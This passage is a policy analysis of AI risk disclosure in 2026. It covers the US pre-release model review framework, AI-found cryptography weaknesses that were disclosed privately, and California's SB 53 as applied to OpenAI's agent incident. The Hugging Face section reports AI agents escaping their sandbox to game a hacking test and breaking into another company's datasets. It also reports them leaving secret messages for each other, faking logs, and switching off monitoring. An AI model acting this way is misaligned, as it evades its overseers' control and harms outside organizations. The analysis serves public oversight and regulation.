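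According to Roytburg and Nolan, OpenAI had called GPT-5.6 "competitive with" Mythos on an important cybersecurity benchmark but said the model stayed below the "critical" level in the company's own safety framework. Sol, the most powerful version, found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working attack. OpenAI judged it better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. The company accepted the limits as the quickest route to a general release, which followed on July 9, but objected to making them permanent. It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

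That objection has some merit for a power company or a hospital. Thirteen days is a short delay, but early access is most useful before attackers have the same model, and only customers on an approved list had that access.

### The unpublished framework

Both episodes took place before the voluntary framework existed. ONCD reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly returned edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying on August 3 that the framework had been ready by the deadline.

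The next day, officials went through the framework with a group of companies in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the document and would give the details only to participants.

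Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the private rulebook covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the rulebook, companies should submit a version close to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration would review it in a secure setting that logs access.

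Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. That would be a serious gap for infrastructure owners, because attackers can use these models too, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Some smaller labs feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval, and developers of open models didn't know whether they could submit theirs. Exclusion could also help smaller labs, since a company trying to catch up would have fewer requirements to meet. But they could hardly judge the effect on their business without reading the rules.

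It is also unclear whether US officials now test models before Britain's AI Security Institute does, or have asked to. If the institute counts as a trusted partner, the order's wording would put US officials ahead of it by up to 30 days. But in August it wasn't known whether any foreign government qualified, and Britain did not answer Axios's questions. Anthropic's statement on Fable says that both governments took part in testing before launch, but not which went first.

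Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on the subject, told Nolan's readers that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute, asked the White House to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

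The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for the document under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the two sides reached an agreement about producing records, but the government then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal, which became public in early November, came in an October 30 letter covering 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which draws on the government's index, gives a few details:

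- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- Another 28 records, nearly all emails, told AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access. They run from June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to September 17.
- The record that the government cites on its legal authority is a draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24.

### Voluntary review or informal licensing

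The administration's first argument for a voluntary process is speed, because it can begin without waiting for Congress. The June order also promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Another argument is that testing is immature. A Just Security article broadly favorable to the order contrasts AI models with drugs, which have fixed formulas. A model's behavior depends on later training, how people use it and what it is connected to. Experts also dispute many of the tests, and a permanent licensing law based on current ones could become outdated.

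There are also reasons for confidentiality. The October letter argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists. Publishing a cyber benchmark could show attackers which abilities to look for. A company may speak more freely if its rivals won't read what it tells officials.

These arguments justify keeping test details and customer names secret better than they justify keeping the rules of the process secret. A developer could know how to apply, who decides and how to appeal without learning anything about the classified tests. The government says it cannot separate any part of the records for release, and Forlini found it unclear why officials wanted the framework itself kept private.

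Critics say the administration has created a licensing system without a law. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Fortune that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) objects on behalf of Protect Democracy that no legislation authorized the process.

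The government can invite companies to share their models without a statute, but it would need one to require them to do so. According to another analysis in Just Security, the June order invokes no statutory authority that could support mandatory permits. The directive against Anthropic relied on separate export-control powers, although the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it the first known use of its kind.

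The stronger complaint is that officials made their request to OpenAI less than two weeks after the Anthropic directive, while Fable and Mythos were still offline, so a company in OpenAI's position could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened it. Whether the framework amounts to licensing depends largely on what happens if officials still object after the 30 days, which the published order doesn't address.

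### The five questions

The table compares the old duty, in the form the Commerce Department proposed, with the two voluntary arrangements that came after it.

| Question | 2023 duty | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order and framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the notice? | A very large training run, under way or planned | A major new model from a company that has signed | A developer's decision to submit a model |
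| How long does the clock run? | Quarterly notice, then 30 days to answer questions | No public deadline | Access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Who receives it? | Commerce Department | CAISI | Officials from several agencies, with the NSA deciding which models are covered |
| Who must warn those exposed? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though a voluntary clearinghouse helps distribute patches |
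| What record or penalty follows? | Confidential filings that the government could compel | No required public record | Records that the government withholds, and no penalty in the order for staying out |

The June order comes closest to a trigger based on what a model can do, since the NSA is supposed to set a threshold for cyber ability. But participation is voluntary, so a developer whose model crosses that threshold does not have to tell anyone.

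Record-keeping has improved since April, when even the date of Anthropic's briefing was hard to establish. Officials now have dated emails showing which partners they cleared for early access. A rural hospital still cannot learn from these emails whether anyone considered it for early access, or whom to ask for it.

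## The cryptography discoveries disclosed privately in 2026

The flaws that Mythos Preview found in April were in particular software products, and the makers could patch them. Later in the year, AI companies told the US government about weaknesses in the mathematics that much of the world's encryption depends on.

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection over an open network. Related mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a device check that a message or software update came from its claimed sender. Banks use these tools to protect logins, and utilities use them to secure engineers' remote connections and stop equipment from accepting fake updates. Both encryption and signatures depend on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. If someone finds a shortcut for reversing one of these calculations,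 every product that relies on it becomes weaker at once, however carefully its maker wrote the code. Owners then have to replace the algorithm, and sometimes the equipment too.

NIST has been issuing standards for replacement algorithms, known as post-quantum cryptography, since 2024. They are meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most widely used kinds of public-key system. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on switching to them, separate from his order on model testing. It gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Most organizations therefore thought they had years to make the switch.

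### Private talks and a public warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, December 6, 2026) reports that by the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google were telling the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did.

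Reuters was more definite the same day, citing two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source dated Anthropic's pause to October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the New York Times had already reported that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

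On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It is unclear from the public record how this fits with a pause that began in October. Anthropic may have finished the research before the pause.

Two days later, the White House's ONCD, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms in the statement, which the NSA posted on its website. The NSA also published guidance that day for the owners of national security systems. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

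On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their discoveries. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and the companies said they had promptly reported them. They also said that the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

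### The lattice results and the withheld findings

Anthropic shared its lattice results privately before publishing them on November 30. It sent them to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed group of independent cryptographers, on November 16, and it also shared them with the US government. CIRG released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day Anthropic published, so anyone alarmed by the papers could immediately read an expert opinion on them.

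The main result was a new quantum attack on certain problems involving structured lattices, the type used in the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG judged that the attack would need vastly more computation against those standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even their smallest versions.

The attack matters because, if designers enlarged these systems in one particular way, their quantum security would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The NIST standards reach higher security levels differently, by adding components of a fixed size. CIRG still expected others to improve the attack soon. It advised organizations to continue the changeover, choose the highest security level each application can support, and build systems that let them swap algorithms quickly. Anthropic had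 found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

Outsiders know almost nothing comparable about the findings the companies withheld. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to them and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". Some outside cryptographers may have seen the work, but the security researcher Christopher Soghoian writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that, as he understands it, those who know have had to promise secrecy.

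The comparison makes the open route look somewhat better than it is. Anthropic could safely publish the lattice results because nobody can use them, but a practical attack would have needed more care. CIRG also had no power to demand anything from Anthropic, which decided to consult it and chose what to send. Still, a group like CIRG could examine a dangerous finding in private and then tell the public how seriously to take it, without releasing the details. No independent group has publicly done this for the withheld findings.

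### Advice written for national security systems

The NSA addressed its guidance to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified information and other sensitive government and military work. They already had to prepare for a January 1 deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's set of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

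In its press release, the NSA told organizations to list everywhere they use cryptography, assess the risks and then start replacing what matters most. They should require approved algorithms in new purchases and plan for equipment already in use, including new hardware where necessary. New systems should have enough memory and processing power for future algorithms.

According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA used the accompanying advisory to tell operators to find and remove several encryption methods it does not approve for government use, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies widely rely on. The agency did not say that anyone had broken these methods. It suggested that larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, could serve as a stopgap where operators couldn't yet upgrade.

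Civilian owners could use much of this advice. The NSA noted that critical infrastructure also depends on cryptography, and *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) relayed the advice to industrial readers on the trade site ISSSource. The most useful part for a water or power company concerns firmware, the software built into a device. Devices often check firmware updates with a signature method that the owner cannot easily change during the device's working life. A utility that buys controllers with an old method in 2027 may therefore have to keep using it for many years or pay to replace the controllers. Utilities can ask vendors about signature methods now without knowing anything about the secret findings.

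An organization cannot learn from the guidance which of its existing systems to fix first. A hospital might worry most about records that must stay private for decades, while a water company might worry more about a forged command or update. To rank their fixes, both would need to know which algorithm is weaker and roughly how expensive an attack would be.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, have moved their planned changeover from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That is much sooner than the federal deadlines. The date isn't a direct guide for a small utility, because AI companies are unusually attractive targets and can rebuild their software faster than a utility can replace controllers. But it does suggest that 2035 is too late for anything important.

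### The confusion after December 2

In six days, the public received four official or company statements on the private discoveries and the related standards, in addition to the lattice papers. The table compares the four statements.

| Statement | Main audience | How serious | Affected algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONCD, NSA and CISA, December 2 | Industry and the public | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Not named |
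| NSA, December 2 | Owners and vendors of national security systems | "A significant threat", in combination with quantum computing | A list of methods to remove, with no claim that any is broken |
| NIST, December 3 | Organizations changing to new standards | Current standards under review, with a faster timetable to follow | Only "quantum-vulnerable" ones, without names |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | The public | No immediate threat | Not named |

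*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the first two statements. They don't strictly contradict each other, because a danger can be significant without being immediate or widespread. But a utility manager deciding whether to call in staff over the weekend would reasonably have wanted one answer. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly.

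The timing also made the two sets of findings easier to confuse. On December 2, Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies were referring to more than Anthropic's published work, and neither could Sabin (2026) in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Because the lattice papers concern the new standards while the withheld findings concern older cryptography, a reader who confused them might delay the upgrade that officials were urging. The companies cleared up the confusion on December 5.

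In the meantime, people with partial information filled the gap. Soghoian collected several examples:

- Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected encryption library, inferred from the NSA's list that the discovery might concern common 256-bit elliptic curves.
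- The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They can apply the word to an attack that no one could afford to carry out.
- Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the upgrade a strategic priority, not an emergency.

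NIST, which sets the civilian standards, might have settled some of this. Soghoian complains that it posted its statement late on December 3 without linking to it from its home or news pages, and that the confidence it expressed in its post-quantum standards apparently addressed only the published lattice research. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, lost more than 20% of its value. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by December 5 officials and the companies were coordinating to calm people.

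### How much to keep secret

The best argument for secrecy is that the details would help attackers long before defenders could change their systems. An ordinary software flaw usually has to stay secret only until a patch is ready, but replacing public-key encryption takes years. Anyone who learned the method during that time could use it against any organization still using the old algorithm. They could also use it to read old messages they had already copied, which an upgrade would not protect. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

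Even naming the algorithm might help an attacker. If computing power is the main remaining obstacle, as the companies' private estimates suggest, a rival who knew which mathematical problem to work on could avoid wasting effort on the others. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress.

Soghoian replies that people without solid information panic, and that major upgrades go badly when people panic. He compares the likely result to the Y2K repairs without the years of planning and testing, and points out that hurried changes can knock important systems offline. Defenders also need solid information to set priorities. A power company might use elliptic-curve signatures in its equipment and RSA for remote connections. It will eventually have to replace both, but its engineers may only have time for one next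 year, and if they guess wrong, they will spend that year replacing the one that was less at risk.

Soghoian also doubts that secrecy can last. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters, and one of the Reuters sources cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. The changeover takes years, so a few months of secrecy isn't enough time to complete it, although it could still protect the organizations that move first.

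The case for hiding the method is convincing, and few critics seem to want it published. Hiding the algorithm's name is harder to defend, especially after the first week. Attackers could read Prince's and Schneier's posts, but a hospital could hardly justify an emergency budget with a rumor. Officials could also have told equipment makers and infrastructure owners the name in confidence. Perhaps they did in some cases, but Soghoian identifies only one recipient outside the AI companies, Cloudflare.

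CIRG also wants AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks are useful to defenders because they show which algorithms have survived serious testing. A complete list would reveal the weak algorithms by elimination, so the companies might have to share it in confidence or leave some entries out.

### The proposal that the NSA see findings first

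Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking work. Its other proposals include security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms. The agency has shared the draft rules with AI companies. Reuters could not determine whether they would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

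OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide "who sees what when". VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models and cope with an encryption crisis.

*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that others in the industry and independent experts said controls on research would hurt national security. Clearance requirements could exclude the many foreign experts American AI companies employ, and one Reuters source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to its pause, at a time when defenders particularly wanted to know how well older algorithms would hold up. Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing in their joint statement,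 saying that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act".

A first look would also put the NSA in charge of the warning. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to exploit a weakness as well as fix it. Soghoian raises the possibility that it already knew of these weaknesses, though he has no evidence. He doubts that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws covers attacks on mathematics.

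The proposal addresses the part of the system that seems to have worked best, since the companies told the NSA without being required to. Infrastructure owners waited longer for a warning, and nothing Reuters describes would require the NSA to pass a finding on to them or to NIST by a set date. Giving the NSA a first look would be much more useful to infrastructure owners if it came with a deadline for warning them.

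### The five questions

No law required the companies to report a mathematical discovery, so they decided for themselves when to do so. Under the NSA's proposal, a "significant" finding would trigger reporting instead, but that term would need a definition.

There was no deadline either. Anthropic's lattice results became public 14 days after CIRG received them. Outsiders can't calculate the delay for the withheld findings, because the companies won't say when they made them. If VandeHei's account is right, officials had known about the general progress for at least two months when they warned the public, but they may have learned of particular weaknesses later.

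The first known recipients were the NSA and CAISI. Cloudflare also heard about the discoveries at some point. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight technology companies endorsed the government's call on December 2: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. They presumably had some advance notice, since they endorsed the call the day it was issued. No hospital, utility or bank has publicly reported a similar briefing.

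The December warning was broader than the one in April, when the Treasury spoke privately to the largest banks. CISA and other agencies signed a public statement, which a rural water system could read as soon as a Wall Street bank could. But no rule required the agencies to publish it, and the water system still didn't know which of its equipment was at risk.

The public statements are a dated record of what officials and companies chose to disclose. They don't show when the companies first told the government, so outsiders cannot check the claim that they did so promptly. Even if that claim proved false, a regulator could not penalize the companies under any notification duty.

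## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier AI models to notify the state of certain incidents since January 1, 2026. The law's first prominent test came that July, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. State officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

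### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computational operations, counting later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have further duties.

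The law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

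Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

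Deception is therefore the only thing a developer must report before anyone comes to harm.

The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, which need not be Cal OES. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for both developers and the public.

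California's public records law does not apply to these reports. Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because there are so few frontier developers, Cal OES may have to omit a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

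The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaks the safety framework that the law requires it to publish. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't face these penalties. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

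### The attack and its dates

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets.

- In May, OpenAI detected irregular activity, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the local news site Mission Local. Reuters later linked the company to another incident that month, in which agents hijacked a German website.
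- In July, the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarizes. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down without OpenAI's help.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced the breach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes its notice as saying that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been predicting.
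- On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, recounts.
- On August 26, OpenAI published a fuller report.

Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI didn't notice the hacking until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

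It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew before July. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated with the company's permission, but Mission Local reports that their review covered only June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so enforcing it would require the kind of evidence the review left out.

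### Why the attack "did not meet the threshold"

Two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on August 10. Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division at Cal OES, told them that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not go through the definition.

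Snow was clearly right about the parts that require harm. No deaths or injuries were reported, and access to five datasets is far from a billion-dollar loss.

Whether the deception clause applies is less clear. METR found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. The exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception that subverts the developer's controls, and the evaluation OpenAI was running measured hacking ability. OpenAI could argue that getting around controls is part of a hacking test, but the agents' task did not include deceiving the company or attacking an outsider. The exemption would better fit a test described by KQED, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system.

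Officials would still have to find that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. Officials would have to judge whether this made an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage materially more likely. The attack did little damage, but agents that can do this to a technology company might do much more harm to a hospital. Since Snow gave no reasons, outsiders don't know which part of the clause he thought the attack didn't meet.

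A later episode raises the same question. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI said it had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If this happened in ordinary work, the evaluation exemption would not apply. Any report to Cal OES would be confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

Some press summaries make SB 53 look narrower than it is. KQED wrote that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which omits deception. The law's exemption for evaluations applies only to deception, so a developer would still have to report a loss of control that injured someone during a test. But KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation.

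Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, made a different mistake at the hearing. She said a loss of control would count only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage, but a single bodily injury is enough under the statute.

If lawmakers removed the evaluation exemption from SB 53 and changed nothing else, the Hugging Face attack still might not be reportable, because officials could find that it did not demonstrate enough catastrophic risk.

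### The state's defense of a narrow trigger

Cal OES told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since an emergency office does not need a report each time an employee falls for a phishing email.

Companies also disclosed a good deal of information voluntarily. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. It notified those organizations. Meta disclosed a similar incident. Bauer-Kahan, a critic of the law, told the hearing that the companies' accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

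The lawsuit suggests that voluntary disclosure was less complete than it had seemed. According to Xinhua, the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but if the figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the total. The figures also weaken the worry that a broader trigger would overwhelm the state, because a few specialists could read 80 reports.

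Newsom's office answered critics by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The text is less flexible than that suggests. Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident. Snow said Cal OES was evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change.

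### Attempts to widen the law

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. On August 21, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents while still training or evaluating them. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information.

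This wording would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring any injury. It would serve infrastructure owners less well, because it might not cover an agent that broke into a water plant and stopped a pump but had no access to confidential information. The monitoring requirement could help more, since a developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed.

Focusing SB 53 on unreleased models would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the law already applies to a company that has only started training a frontier model, and incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. The law's requirements for harm and catastrophic risk excluded the July attack.

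Anthropic's Kyla Guru pointed out another gap at the hearing. One of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model, and she suggested that the computing threshold might be too high. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, so it might also have given the state better evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. Wiener has an interest in defending his bill, and nobody can know how officials would have applied it.

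The Legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 before its session ended. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In late October, lawmakers were still calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that California would still need to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

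### What a better trigger would have changed

The case mostly supports the claim that a duty to notify is only as effective as the definition of what triggers it. SB 53 had a named recipient, a deadline and a substantial penalty, but none of them applied.

But a broader trigger, such as one requiring a report whenever a model broke into another organization's systems, would have done little about the July attack itself. If OpenAI discovered its role on July 21, it would have had until August 5 to tell Cal OES, two weeks after it told the public. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then.

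A trigger that covered the May activity could have been far more useful, because a report within 15 days would have reached the state by mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behavior in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time. Outsiders know too little about the May activity to judge how alarming it looked then. Still, the Frontier Model Forum would leave this kind of early sign to voluntary channels, which did not produce a public warning in this case.

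The table applies four possible triggers to three events. The last column covers Mythos Preview's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, before anyone had misused it.

| Trigger | German website, May | Hugging Face, July | Mythos Preview's hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as written | No, according to Mission Local | No, according to the state | No |
| OpenAI's proposed wording | Only if the agents could have compromised confidential information | Yes | Probably not |
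| Any loss of control during testing | Yes, if the agents were under test | Yes | No |
| A set score on a test of hacking ability | Only if the model had reached the score | Only if the model had reached the score | Yes |

A reporting trigger based on loss of control would miss a model that behaves perfectly in the laboratory but would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, while one based on test scores could miss a weaker model that escapes its developer's control. A state that wanted reports of both would need two triggers. New York and the EU have each written their own definitions of what developers must report.

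### Could the quarterly summaries carry the news?

SB 53 requires one kind of report to the state even when no incident has occurred. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about. Snow expected the summaries to help the state identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit.

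Cal OES could learn of a capability jump from a summary before the model's release. For example, if a company's engineers found that a new model they were using could break into well-defended networks, the company's assessment might discuss what would happen if the model escaped.

However, this duty is poorly suited to most capability jumps. It covers danger from the developer's own use of a model, while the main worry about Mythos Preview was that attackers would obtain a similar model. The developer also decides how much detail to include. The law mentions written updates "as appropriate" but sets no deadline for them, so a company that found a jump the day after sending a summary could wait three months to mention it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after a few weeks of testing, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the news was public.

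SB 53 addresses risks from released models by requiring large developers to publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Infrastructure owners can read this report, but developers do not have to publish it until they deploy the model.

Lawmakers could fill the gap by extending an existing requirement. SB 53 makes large developers publish frameworks that describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to tell Cal OES when a model crosses one. Adding that requirement would tie reporting to capabilities without a new official test. Developers would still set their own thresholds, and a company could set them high to avoid reporting, although it would have to publish and justify any material change to its framework.

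The Legislature seems to have wanted this kind of warning. Its findings at the start of SB 53 describe incident reporting as a way for government to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But the Legislature defined reportable incidents mostly as cases in which those capabilities have already hurt someone.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to Xinhua, he relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

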